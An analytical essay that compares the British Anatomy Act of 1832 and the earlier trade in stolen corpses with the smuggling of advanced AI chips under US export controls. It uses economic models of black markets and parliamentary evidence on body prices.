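# The 1832 Anatomy Act, the Black Market in Corpses and the Smuggling of Advanced AI Chips

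## What the 1832 Act changed and what the chip controls restrict

The Anatomy Act 1832 was a British statute that allowed whoever lawfully held a dead body to release it to an anatomist for dissection. Most of the bodies released this way were unclaimed, meaning that no relative came forward to bury them, and they were usually those of paupers in an institution. Before the Act, hanged murderers were almost the only people whose bodies anatomists in Britain could lawfully dissect. Anatomists bought the other bodies they needed from resurrectionists, who dug them up soon after burial. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Smugglers have been evading those restrictions, which is why people compare chip smuggling to the trade in corpses.

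The trade in stolen bodies grew out of a shortage of corpses before the Anatomy Act, which Parliament passed to end both. Some illicit dealing continued afterwards on a smaller scale. "Black market" here means trade that breaks the law at some stage, even if the final sale is lawful where it takes place. Selling controlled chips inside China, for example, breaks no Chinese law, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, points out in *Diversion and resale* (2026).

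### The shortage before 1832

Georgian surgeons operated on conscious patients. Working quickly was the main way they could limit suffering, and they learned to do it by dissecting corpses. Anatomists also wanted bodies for research. According to Salomone's *Body donation in Georgian London* (2026), the Scottish anatomist William Hunter, who founded a London anatomy school in the 1760s, used several bodies in each course so that students could compare stages of the same disease. He also urged students to find bodies of their own. Hunter considered a body more than a week old "of little use", so schools could not stockpile bodies and needed fresh ones throughout the teaching season.

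The lawful bodies came from the gallows. The Murder Act, *An act for better preventing the horrid crime of murder* (1752), required a judge who condemned a murderer to order either that surgeons dissect the body or that the sheriff hang it in chains. Nobody could bury a murderer's body until surgeons had dissected it. In London and Middlesex the sheriff delivered the body to the hall of the Surgeons' Company and got a receipt; elsewhere the judge named a surgeon to receive it. Anyone who tried to rescue the body by force risked seven years' transportation to America. Parliament's stated aim was to add "some further terror and peculiar mark of infamy" to hanging, and any benefit to anatomists was a by-product.

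The courts supplied few bodies for dissection. King (2017), in *Punishing the Criminal Corpse*, counted the sentences using county sheriffs' claims to the Treasury for the cost of each hanging, a source with few gaps. Between 1752 and 1832, judges in England and Wales sentenced 923 people to dissection, or about twelve a year. Fewer than that were fully dissected, because a few surgeons returned the corpse to the family after some token cuts, and some remote districts had no medical man able and willing to do the work.

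London's share was tiny. King (2016), in *Getting Away with Murder in Eighteenth Century England*, puts it at two bodies a year over the whole period and one a year in the 1820s, when the capital's surgeons needed at least 500. (Salomone gives the figure of 923 for London alone, which would make its surgeons nearly six times better supplied than they were.)

Sources disagree on whether the Murder Act increased the legal supply of bodies. The National Archives' *Body Snatchers*, a teaching pack built on Home Office papers, says the Act gave students more bodies to study legally than ever before. Devereaux (2023) argues in *The Murder Act* that it sharply reduced the number of criminals dissected in London, because it confined dissection almost entirely to murderers. King, considering England and Wales as a whole, doubts that the numbers were higher before 1752. The London figures tend to support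 Devereaux, since Salomone reports three lawful bodies a year before the Act and King reports an average of two after it.

King attributes the low numbers to juries. Between 1791 and 1805 the London courts dealt with more than a hundred people accused of murder, but only 15 were hanged. Many of the killings had happened in fights, and jurors preferred to acquit or to convict of manslaughter. This explains why the surgeons got two bodies instead of a few more, but not the overall shortage. If all the accused had been hanged, London would have had perhaps seven or eight bodies a year, which is far short of 500 and too few to keep even one medical school going.

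In the 1780s Parliament had a chance to increase the supply of bodies while still taking them only from executions. Some provincial surgeons enlisted William Wilberforce, later famous as an opponent of the slave trade, in a proposal to send them the bodies of executed robbers and other serious property offenders as well as those of murderers. The proposal failed. The University of Leicester's project on the criminal corpse quotes an objection from Lord Loughborough, a senior judge, which concerned deterrence and did not address the needs of anatomy. He argued that if burglars and murderers faced the same punishment, a burglar would have no reason to stop short of murder.

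Meanwhile, new medical schools kept opening. The law did little to deter people from supplying them with bodies, because a corpse was not property and so could not be stolen. Digging up a body was only a misdemeanour, but taking the shroud or jewellery with it was a felony, as Salomone notes, so careful grave robbers left them behind. Devereaux attributes "epidemical levels of grave robbery" to the Murder Act's failure to supply enough bodies. I think the growth of the schools also contributed, since twelve bodies a year is a shortage only if demand is much higher. Some suppliers eventually turned to murder, most notoriously William Burke and William Hare in Edinburgh in 1828, and a London gang did the same in 1831.

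### The text of the Act

The Anatomy Act took effect on 1 August 1832, and a medical journal printed it in full that October. In the preamble, Parliament conceded that "the legal supply of human bodies for such anatomical examination is insufficient" and that people had committed "great and grievous crimes", lately including murder, to sell bodies to anatomists. A preamble is lawmakers' own account of their motives and so deserves some suspicion, but this one agrees with King's count, which is based on sheriffs' expense claims and is independent of the reformers.

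Section 7, the Act's main provision, let an executor or anyone else with lawful possession of a body permit its dissection. An undertaker who held the body only to bury it could not. The Act prohibited dissection if the dead person had objected, either in writing at any time or aloud before two witnesses during the final illness, or if the surviving spouse or any known relative insisted on burial.

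The Act does not use the words "pauper", "workhouse" or "unclaimed", but its rules on possession covered the workhouse poor. When someone died in a workhouse with no family at hand, the people who ran it had possession of the body and could permit dissection if no one had objected. Even a properly witnessed objection blocked the dissection only if the person holding the body knew of it. Section 8 let people ask for their own dissection, but their nearest relatives could overrule them.

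Around this power Parliament built a system of permits and records:

- Anatomists needed a licence from the Home Secretary (in Ireland, the Chief Secretary). Any qualified doctor, teacher of anatomy or student at an anatomy school could apply, with the signatures of two magistrates.
- Nobody could move a body for dissection until 48 hours after death, with 24 hours' notice to the local inspector. A doctor who would take no part in the dissection had to certify the cause of death.
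- The anatomist who received the body had to send the inspector that certificate within a day, together with the dead person's name, age, sex and last address so far as anyone knew them, and keep a copy in a book.
- After the dissection came a decent burial, and proof of it within six weeks of the body's arrival.

The death certificate looks like a direct response to Burke and Hare, whose victims had no doctor to certify how they died. The government was to appoint at least three inspectors, each paid no more than £100 a year. They could visit any dissecting room at any time and reported every body to the government each quarter. One of the first, J. C. Somerville, promised the anatomy teachers in a letter of 30 August 1832 that he would treat their returns as "strictly secret and confidential", apart from the reports the Act required.

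Section 16 ended dissection as a punishment. A court could instead order a murderer's body hung in chains or buried inside the prison, so the anatomists lost the only source the old law had given them. That source had supplied one body a year in London, so losing it probably made little difference to them. The change mattered more for the meaning of dissection, which had been a mark of infamy for murderers for eighty years and could now happen to a person who died poor and alone.

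The Act did not ban the sale of bodies, make body snatching a crime or raise the penalty for it. The punishments in section 18, up to three months in prison or a fine of up to £50, were for breaking the Act's own rules. Section 14 protected anatomists from prosecution if they followed those rules, but not if they took in a body without its certificate. The Act therefore put some pressure on buyers. It did not target the resurrectionists directly, and relied on a lawful supply to take away their customers.

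### Chips, training and the American rules

An advanced AI chip is a processor that performs a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. Training a large AI model consists almost entirely of these operations. The model is made up of billions of adjustable numbers, and developers train it by running vast amounts of text or other data through it and slightly changing those numbers after each batch.

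One chip is too slow for a large training run. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second at its peak. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand of them, sharing the work perfectly and always running at peak speed, would need about 58 days. Real chips fall well short of that, so developers use more of them or wait longer. The chips also have to exchange results constantly, so builders pack them into servers and wire the servers together in data centres.

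Because chips differ so much in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI bases the conversion on 8-bit operations per second. On that scale, 400 of Nvidia's older A100s equal 126 H100-equivalents, and one newer B200 equals about 2.5. The American AI company xAI had about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 3% of the world's stock.

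An export control forbids sending listed goods to certain places or users without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets a licence to export chips. Whether a sale is allowed depends largely on the end user, the person or firm that will actually use the goods. Diversion is sending goods that were lawfully sold to one declared user on to another who is not allowed to have them, as when a company in Southeast Asia buys servers for its own data centre and then ships them to Shenzhen. The American controls still apply when a foreign owner resells a chip in another country, and they also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

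The rules have changed often. The main steps so far:

- October 2022: the Commerce Department begins to require a licence for chips above set performance levels going to China.
- November 2023: a revised rule takes effect on the 17th. It keeps the China-wide requirement, moves the technical thresholds and lets chips for consumer products through, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. It also covers companies with headquarters in China, wherever in the world they want the chips.
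- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends licensing to many more countries and gives them allocations, with refusal as the policy beyond that point. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the rule.
- April 2025: the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, comes under a licence requirement, which the government relaxes in July.
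- September 2025: the Bureau extends its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. It suspends the change in November, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) the suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027.
- January 2026: for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips, the Bureau replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
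- May 2026: the Bureau issues guidance that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence too. A spokesperson told Quartz that this had been the law since 2023, as Tolomia (2026) reported.
- November 2026: a rule on remote access takes effect on the 19th, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

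The November 2026 rule covers rented computing, which means using chips in someone else's data centre over a network. Until then a Chinese company could generally rent abroad the chips it could not import. Now exporters need a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold in the Bureau's unit of processing performance. It equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so those deals may end up in dispute.

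### Which side of 1832

The chip controls resemble the law before 1832. Chinese companies want far more advanced chips than they can lawfully import, much as London's anatomists wanted far more bodies than executions could supply. The Anatomy Act resembles a decision to widen lawful access to chips, and the closest American move so far is the January 2026 change to the rules on the H200. The resurrectionists' trade in the 1810s and 1820s is therefore evidence about the effects of a tight limit, while what happened after 1832 is evidence about the effects of loosening one.

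Both systems use the word "licence", which can make them seem more alike than they are. In 1832 almost any medical man or student could get a licence with two magistrates' signatures, and it was meant to let bodies reach the anatomists. An application to send the best AI chips to China starts from a presumption of denial.

The laws also had different purposes, and I think the comparison is weakest here. The shortage of corpses was an unintended effect of the 1752 law, so Parliament could end it by giving anatomists a larger legal supply, and gave up only a punishment for murderers. The poor lost more, because their unclaimed bodies could now be dissected. The chip controls are meant to create a shortage in China. Washington could probably put most of the smugglers out of business by letting Nvidia sell freely to Chinese buyers, but that would mean abandoning the controls. The number of robbed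 graves was a fair test of the Anatomy Act, but the number of smuggled chips is only part of a test of export controls, because a chip that reaches a Chinese laboratory lawfully computes just as fast as a smuggled one.

The two black markets also have different sources of supply. Before 1832, no anatomist in the country could lawfully buy enough bodies, so the illicit supply had to come from graves. Chips are sold openly to most of the world, so a smuggler needs only a buyer whose paperwork looks clean.

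## What economic theory predicts when legal supply is limited

Before 1832 the legal supply of bodies hardly depended on price, because judges did not send surgeons more murderers' bodies when medical schools offered more money. Similarly, a Chinese company cannot get an American licence for chips by bidding higher. Economists treat this kind of limit as a fixed quantity. Buyers take all the legal units, and anyone who still wants more at the going price turns to the black market.

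Illicit sellers enter a market once the price covers the cost of getting the good, the bribes and precautions they need to avoid being caught or prosecuted, and the punishment they can expect. If many sellers compete, the price settles at about that level, because anyone who charges more loses customers to the others.

### An invented market for bodies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a city's anatomists want 1,000 − 50P bodies a year, where P is the price in guineas (a guinea was 21 shillings), and that resurrectionists will supply any number at 8 guineas each. At that price the anatomists want 600 bodies. If the gallows provide 12, resurrectionists sell the other 588. Without resurrectionists, the price would have to reach nearly 20 guineas before demand fell to 12, so the black market also makes bodies cheaper.

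If Parliament now provides 500 lawful bodies a year, resurrectionists still sell 100, and the price stays at 8 guineas because the last 100 bodies must come from people who will not dig for less. A reformer who looked only at prices would wrongly conclude that the new law had done nothing. If Parliament provides 700, the price has to fall to 6 guineas before anatomists will take them all, and the illicit trade ends because nobody will dig for that price.

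Increasing the legal supply of bodies shrinks the black market, but removes it only when that supply passes 600, the number anatomists want at the resurrectionists' price. This turning point moves with demand. If new medical schools opened and anatomists wanted 200 more bodies at every price, 700 lawful bodies would no longer be enough, and resurrectionists would sell the other 100.

The example assumes that resurrectionists can supply the six-hundredth body as cheaply as the first. If some of them will work for less than others, the legal supply has to be larger. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, give a formula for this. When legal sales rise by Q, illicit sales change by

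−Q × S / (S − D)

where S is the number of extra units illicit sellers offer when the price goes up by one guinea (or dollar), and D is the change in the number buyers want, which is negative. Here D is −50. If S is 150, each additional lawful body displaces only three-quarters of a stolen one, because the price falls and anatomists buy more in total. Going from 12 to 500 lawful bodies then leaves 222 stolen ones, selling at about 5½ guineas, and it takes 796 lawful bodies to end the trade. Displacement is one for one only if illicit sellers can expand at constant cost or if buyers want the same number whatever the price.

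### When legal sales feed the black market

The analysis so far assumes that legal supply doesn't affect what buyers want or what illicit sellers pay to operate. Hsiang and Sekar doubt that this holds in general, based on evidence from the ivory trade. An international treaty banned the trade in 1989. In 2008, the treaty's governing body let China and Japan make a one-time purchase of 107 tons of stockpiled ivory, which supporters hoped would undercut poachers. Field workers in Africa and Asia had been recording since 2002 what share of the dead elephants they found had been killed by poachers, which provided a baseline for comparison.

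Hsiang and Sekar found that illegal ivory production jumped by about 66% when the sale was announced, and estimated that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71%. Legal ivory may have made buying respectable, or made poached tusks easier to pass off as lawful. Other causes are hard to rule out because the sale was a single event that affected the whole world market at once. Still, Hsiang and Sekar found no similar jump in natural elephant deaths, in the poaching of other species or in Chinese purchases of other precious materials.

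The respectability effect was probably weak among anatomists, who were already buying stolen bodies. It is probably also weak among Chinese AI companies, which want chips for their computing power. Passing off illegal goods as legal seems the more serious danger in both trades, because a stolen body with a forged certificate looks much like one from a workhouse, and a smuggled H200 is physically identical to a licensed one.

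*EASI Drugs in the Streets of Colombia* (2025) projects that if legalisation halved the price of marijuana in Colombia, the illegal market would shrink sharply but survive alongside the legal one. This result is closer to the invented example. A projection from estimated demand deserves less weight than a count of dead elephants, but it suggests that not every illicit good behaves like ivory.

### What enforcement does to prices and spending

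The standard analysis of enforcement is by three economists, Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*. They take illegal drugs as their main example. The expected cost of delivering one illicit unit is

(c + A + pF) / (1 − p)

where c is what the unit would cost in a lawful trade, A is spending on avoiding the authorities, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the punishment per unit, converted into money. Dividing by 1 − p allows for confiscation, since the units that get through have to pay for those that do not.

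The resurrectionists' price of 8 guineas could reflect costs of 3 guineas a body for digging and carting and 1 for bribes, a one-in-five chance that the authorities intercept the body, and a punishment as bad as losing 12 guineas. The expected punishment would then be 2.4 guineas a body, and the formula would give (3 + 1 + 2.4) / 0.8 = 8. Of this, 3 guineas would cover digging and carting, 1 bribes, 1 bodies lost to the authorities and 3 the risk of punishment.

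If the authorities intercepted about 27% of the bodies instead of 20%, and bribes stayed the same, the price would rise to 10 guineas. With 12 lawful bodies available, resurrectionists would then sell 488 bodies instead of 588. Fewer graves would be robbed, but the resurrectionists' revenue would rise from 4,704 guineas to 4,880.

Whether spending rises or falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price rises by one per cent. Demand is inelastic if this figure is between 0 and −1, and elastic if it is below −1. Suppose, again with invented figures, that tougher enforcement pushes the black-market price of a chip from 1.5 to 2 times its list price.

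| Price elasticity of demand | Smuggled chips bought | Total spending on them | Spending above list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | down 13% | up 15% | up 73% |
| −1.5 | down 35% | down 13% | up 30% |

Becker and colleagues focus on total spending. In a competitive trade with constant costs, revenue equals the value of the resources sellers use. When demand is inelastic, a crackdown therefore draws more labour and money into smuggling even as it reduces consumption. They put the elasticity of demand for illegal drugs at around −0.5 but concede that estimates vary widely and none is reliable.

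For chips, the last column may matter more. It shows the smuggling premium (the amount by which the black-market price exceeds the lawful price) multiplied by the number of chips. If smugglers pay about list price for the chips, only the premium is left to cover couriers, shell companies, bribes and risk. The premium on each chip doubles in this example, so the money available for smuggling grows unless sales fall by more than half, which would take an elasticity of about −2.4. Elastic demand is therefore less reassuring for chip enforcement than it appears from total spending.

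For drugs, the distinction hardly matters because nearly all of the street price is a cost of illegality. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) breaks down the American retail price of cocaine in 1990. The wholesale price in Colombia made up 1%, compensation for the risk of prison 24%, and compensation for the risk of violence 33%.

Enforcement also removes a larger share of a black market that legal supply has already shrunk. In the invented city, raising the resurrectionists' cost from 8 to 10 guineas prevents 100 thefts whether there are 12 lawful bodies or 500. Those 100 thefts are 17% of the illicit trade when there are 12 lawful bodies, and all of it when there are 500. Parliament could therefore have ended this imaginary trade with 500 lawful bodies instead of 600 if it had also made grave robbing somewhat riskier.

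The argument for more checks on chip exports relies on the same mechanism. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) acknowledges that smugglers could evade any single check it proposes, but argues that each one makes smuggling more expensive and difficult, and that these effects compound. In Becker and colleagues' formula, such checks raise A and p, which raises the price at which smuggling becomes profitable.

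### When a ban is worth enforcing

Becker and colleagues also ask whether a government should enforce a ban at all, and their answer is much more pessimistic than most drug policy implies. Even if enforcement cost the government nothing, with an elasticity of −0.5, preventing the sale of one unit would deprive a user of something worth its price and raise the total cost of supplying the remaining units by about the same amount. The ban would therefore be worth enforcing only if the unit would have done harm worth more than twice its price. Even with an elasticity of −1.5, enforcement would be worthwhile only if the unit's value to society as a whole were less than a third of its price.

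They prefer a tax on lawful sales to a ban. If anyone could lawfully supply bodies at 3 guineas, a tax of just under 5 guineas would keep the price just under 8 guineas. Anatomists would buy about 600 bodies, as they do under the ban, but nearly 3,000 guineas a year would go to the Treasury instead of being lost to bribes, confiscation and punishment. The government would still need to punish tax evaders, but only enough to make evading the tax cost more than paying it. A higher tax could cut consumption below its level under a ban. This works only if lawful sellers can produce more when buyers will pay for it, which is possible with chips but was not with corpses.

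The argument does not fully apply to export controls. Becker and colleagues count the user's loss and the trafficker's expenses as losses to society, but the US government has little reason to count a Chinese laboratory's extra spending as a loss and might well see it as a gain. A tax that left the same number of chips in China would raise revenue without reducing the computing power there. It would also do little to stop a military buyer with a large budget. This way of counting losses suits Georgian Britain better, because the anatomists, the resurrectionists and the families of the dead all lived under the same government. Each theft also hurt a family that had no part in the sale, a kind of harm that smuggling a chip does not in itself cause.

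### Replies from research on drug markets

The fall in American cocaine prices is the hardest fact to reconcile with the theory that dealers charge for risk. According to Caulkins and Reuter, a seller's risk of prison was probably more than five times as high in 2005 as in 1985, yet the price was only a quarter of what it had been. They still accept the theory, which Reuter helped to develop, but argue that it describes a settled market in the long run, whereas the cocaine market of the 1980s was still growing fast. If a trade grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk on each kilogram halves.

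This explains the steep fall in prices in the 1980s better than the slower decline afterwards, when the market was no longer expanding. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that weaker demand and less violence among dealers contributed to the later decline. They also cite an estimate that prices would have fallen even further without the crackdown. A falling price is therefore poor evidence that enforcement has had no effect.

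Caulkins and Reuter's account, unlike Becker and colleagues' model, implies that a small black market may stay small under modest enforcement, because buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other and the police can concentrate on a few people. Once it has become a mass market, the same effort hardly affects it. Caulkins and Reuter admit that this is difficult to test, since a market that never grew leaves few traces. If it is true of chips, early enforcement was worth more than the same effort would be now.

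Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, separate the effect of a ban from the effect of enforcing it harder. Prohibition raises drug prices far above what they would be in a legal market, but they found little evidence that more arrests, imprisonment or seizures raise them further. The studies were few and all had substantial problems, so the lack of evidence partly reflects how little research has been done. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that doubling prosecutions would come close to doubling the smuggling premium.

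Other economists have changed the assumptions about who sells and who gets punished. Caulkins, Reuter and Taylor, in *Can Supply Restrictions Lower Price?*, model a drug trade in which violent dealers raise their rivals' costs, so locking up the violent ones can make drugs cheaper. Prieger and Kulick (2014), in *Violence in Illicit Markets*, show that when enforcement also targets buyers, inelastic demand no longer guarantees that enforcement raises revenue.

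Suppose that in the invented city, buying a stolen body exposes an anatomist to expected trouble worth 2 guineas. Anatomists behave as if the price were 10 guineas, so resurrectionists sell 488 bodies, as they did when the extra risk fell on them. But the resurrectionists receive only 8 guineas for each body, so their revenue falls to 3,904 guineas instead of rising to 4,880. This makes the Anatomy Act's pressure on anatomists who took in bodies without a certificate look sensible. Prieger and Kulick also find that revenue can fall when a few large sellers dominate the trade, so it matters whether chip smugglers are many or few. The tobacco company Altria paid for their work, which also analyses a ban on menthol cigarettes, but the point about buyers can be checked by hand.

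*Undesirable Goods, Illegal Trade and Taxation*, an unpublished working paper (Bertomeu 2005), models how sellers decide whether to enter an illegal trade. Each seller who enters runs a fixed legal risk, however little he sells, and must decide without knowing who else will enter. If a lone illegal seller's profit would be twice the cost of that risk, there is an even chance that nobody enters. A cheap legal supplier deters entry by limiting what a lone seller can charge. Raising the legal price can backfire, because it attracts more illegal sellers, whose competition pushes prices down. In the model, however, the legal supplier can serve everyone who wants to buy, unlike the gallows or a capped number of export licences.

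### Leakage is not the same as failure

A restriction usually creates a black market if the lawful quantity is smaller than what buyers want at the smugglers' price. In the invented city, any limit below 600 bodies would create one. The existence of a black market is therefore not enough to show that a restriction has failed.

Leakage is the quantity of a restricted good that reaches forbidden buyers despite the restriction. To judge how far the black market undoes the restriction, we compare leakage with what those buyers would have had without it. If anatomists could buy freely at 3 guineas, they would take 850 bodies. Under the old law they get 600. Although 98% of those are stolen, the law still keeps 250 bodies from them, so the black market has undone about 70% of the restriction.

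Leakage alone does not determine whether a restriction is worth having. If nobody had robbed graves, the law before 1832 would have had no leakage, but London's surgeons would have had only a body or two a year to learn on. A chip control that leaked heavily could still be worth having if the remaining shortage slowed a dangerous military programme and the control was cheap to run. Judging that requires an estimate of the value of the delay, which supply and demand curves do not provide.

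### What the theory needs from data

The most obvious gap in the evidence is the price elasticity of demand for smuggled chips. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) uses elasticities between −0.2 and −0.7 for AI computing, but these are assumptions based on studies of internet services. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates only how the amount of text developers process per request responds to a model's price. The estimate is −0.12 or +0.19 depending on the statistical method, so even the sign is uncertain. Neither paper's figures cover smuggled hardware. A Chinese company can also buy domestic chips or rent computing abroad where the rules allow it, so its demand for smuggled chips is probably more elastic than the world's demand for computing.

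A fall in the black-market price of chips would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that enforcement had weakened, that more legal chips had arrived or that buyers had lost interest. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes the same problem in a field experiment with vendors who sold hake illegally. Inspections should raise the price of the fish, and a campaign to discourage customers should lower it. If both happen at once, the price could rise or fall, but vendors should sell less.

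The cost of expanding the illicit trade is just as uncertain, and it determines how many smuggled chips each licensed one would displace. Resurrectionists needed fresh graves within reach of a cart, and as they used up the easy ones they presumably had to travel further or take more risks. Chip smugglers draw on a lawful market that covers most of the world, so their costs may rise more slowly with volume. If so, licensed sales of the same chips would displace smuggled ones almost one for one, unless the licensed sales also made smuggling easier to hide.

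## Parliamentary testimony and prices: the trade in stolen bodies before 1832

The House of Commons Select Committee on Anatomy is the source of much of what historians know about how many stolen bodies anatomists bought and what they paid for them. Henry Warburton, the MP who later took the Anatomy Act through the Commons, moved for the inquiry on 22 April 1828, and the House ordered its report printed three months later. A medical journal reprinted the report that October in its news column, *Intelligence*.

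### The witnesses and what they wanted

The committee questioned 40 people, 25 of them medical men. These included Sir Astley Cooper, a leading London surgeon who spent large sums on resurrectionists, and Granville Sharp Pattison. According to the bibliographical note *Report from the select committee on anatomy*, Pattison had been indicted for body snatching at 23. Three witnesses were resurrectionists, whom the committee identified only by letters because crowds sometimes attacked men in the trade. Most of the other twelve were public officials, including police officers and a magistrate. No group of witnesses represented the workhouse poor, whose bodies the committee later recommended for dissection.

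The medical men wanted cheap bodies and safety from prosecution, and safety had just become urgent. Magistrates had generally left buyers alone unless the buyers had taken part in the digging. Then, in February 1828, a court near Liverpool convicted an anatomy teacher over a stolen body, and on 14 March a Lancaster jury convicted a medical student and a stationer's apprentice of possessing a woman's body that they knew had come from a grave. The fines were only £20 and £5, but the verdict exposed nearly every anatomist in England to the same charge. Warburton made his motion less than six weeks later. *A common law power to dissect* (2025), a legal history, notes that such trials led some people to think that merely having a corpse was a crime.

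The committee treated the anatomists gently. It focused on London partly because it could check with the leading surgeons there that publicity would not harm their interests. It took evidence from provincial schools only by letter.

The resurrectionists stood to lose their living if reform succeeded, so they had a motive to play up how well they served the schools, but they admitted that nearly everyone in the trade was also a thief. One of them, "C. D.", gave figures from his own book. Bailey, in *The Diary of a Resurrectionist, 1811-1812* (1896), identified him as almost certainly Joseph Naples, a former sailor and gravedigger whose diary for parts of those two years survives. Naples seems to have kept it to track deliveries and divide the money, and he was not trying to persuade Parliament, so it is a useful check on the testimony. Salomone complains that Bailey, librarian of the Royal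 College of Surgeons, tidied the spelling and punctuation, but these changes should not affect the counts of bodies or sums of money.

Officials had less at stake. Most witnesses wanted the anatomists to pay for burial, which would save parishes the cost of a funeral for every pauper they handed over.

Ann Millard had given a much angrier account three years earlier. After her husband was prosecuted for body snatching, she published an attack on the local officials and medical schools that she said were complicit in the trade, while respectable gentlemen went on buying bodies. *London’s Body-Snatching Business of the Resurrection Men Exposed, 1825* explains that she wanted revenge, but Cooper's records of payments to resurrectionists support her claim that gentlemen were buying.

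Prices are probably the most reliable part of the committee's evidence, since both buyers and sellers reported them and Naples's diary matches his testimony. The estimate of how many bodies each student should dissect is less reliable, because it came from the medical profession, which wanted the bodies.

### How many bodies London needed and got

Warburton gave Parliament a lower figure for the legal supply of bodies than the national average of about twelve dissection sentences a year. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that murderers in London and Middlesex did "not exceed five on an average in seven years". He was counting only the bodies that the law sent to the College of Surgeons in London. His wording could mean five a year or five in seven years, but the second reading fits better with the one body a year that King found for London in the 1820s. A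 low number suited Warburton's argument, but the smaller area is enough to explain the difference.

The committee reported that just over 800 students attended London's anatomy schools in 1828, but only about 500 of them dissected, using between 450 and 500 bodies a year. For 1826 it reported 592 bodies and 701 students. A drop of 200 in the number dissecting over two years is hard to explain, so the two counts probably rest on different definitions of a dissecting student. On either count there was slightly less than one body per dissecting student, and the London courts supplied less than half of one per cent of the total.

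Witnesses thought a student needed at least three bodies over the usual sixteen months of study, two for learning anatomy and one for practising operations. For 500 students that comes to 1,125 bodies a year, more than twice what they had. Some contemporaries thought the profession exaggerated its needs. The Spectator's *Anatomy* (1828), which supported the committee, quoted a rival publication's complaint that there were far too many amateurs in the dissecting rooms, and its remedy of making every student pledge his own body to the school. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the 300 students who did not dissect, some of whom would have done so if bodies had been cheaper.

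Warburton estimated that students needed about 2,000 bodies a year. He allowed two bodies for each student and assumed that the students who had gone abroad would return. Robert Peel, the Home Secretary, told him the calculation was "one of the worst possible topics" to bring into his speech.

The committee's figure of 450 to 500 covers only London. The historian Ruth Richardson has suggested that body snatchers robbed several thousand graves a year across the country. Edinburgh had more than 400 medical students in the 1820s, according to National Geographic's *They robbed graves and got away with it*, and if they used bodies at London's rate, the two cities together needed fewer than 1,000 a year. For Richardson's figure to be right, the provincial schools, private practitioners and Ireland must have taken at least as many again. Unused bodies would not account for the difference, since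 Naples testified that in 1809–10 his gang sold 349 bodies in England, sent 37 to Edinburgh and had only 18 left over. Several thousand a year is possible, but nobody at the time kept a national count.

Naples's diary gives a better sense of how many bodies a single gang handled. Its entries for January 1812 add up to about 70, including children, which is more than London's courts gave the surgeons in thirty years.

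### What a body cost

Dealers quoted the price of an adult body in guineas. They called a body under three feet long a "small" and charged for it by the inch.

| Date | Price of an adult body | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1795 | 2 guineas and 5 shillings | Report on a gang exposed in Lambeth |
| About 1798 | 1 to 2 guineas | Select Committee |
| 1809–12 | About 4 guineas | Naples's testimony and diary |
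| 1815–16 | 3 to 4 guineas | Guy's Hospital, in the poet John Keats's time as a student |
| 1828 | 8 to 10 guineas, sometimes 16 | Select Committee |
| November 1831 | 9 guineas, after an asking price of 12 | Sale at King's College, London |

The figure for Guy's comes from a study of Keats quoted on the website PlanetSlade. Cooper told the committee that a body cost about eight guineas in 1828 and that he had paid between two and fourteen over the years. Other witnesses claimed to have paid twenty. Naples's figure of four guineas matches repeated payments in the diary, although Bailey suspected it was too low.

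Anatomists also had costs beyond the price of the bodies. Resurrectionists demanded a fee at the start of the teaching session and "finishing money" at the end, which cost Cooper six guineas in 1827. Teachers often paid for a supplier's legal defence and supported his family if he went to prison. One teacher, R. D. Grainger, spent £50 on a single supplier.

Demand for bodies grew as prices rose. Witnesses put the number of anatomy students in London at 200 soon after war with France began in 1793, 300 in 1798 and 1,000 in 1823. The schools' own returns gave just over 800 in 1828. The legal supply cannot explain the rise in prices, because it stayed at one or two bodies a year in London. Inflation explains little of it, since general prices had largely fallen back from their wartime highs by the late 1820s.

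The committee laid much of the blame on enforcement. It argued that the effect of a more watchful public and stricter courts was "not to suppress exhumation, but to raise the price of bodies", and that the higher price drew more men into the trade. This is what Becker and colleagues' model predicts when demand is inelastic. But the committee wanted to legalise another source of bodies, which gave it a reason to call enforcement futile, and it did not try to separate the effect of stricter courts from that of extra students.

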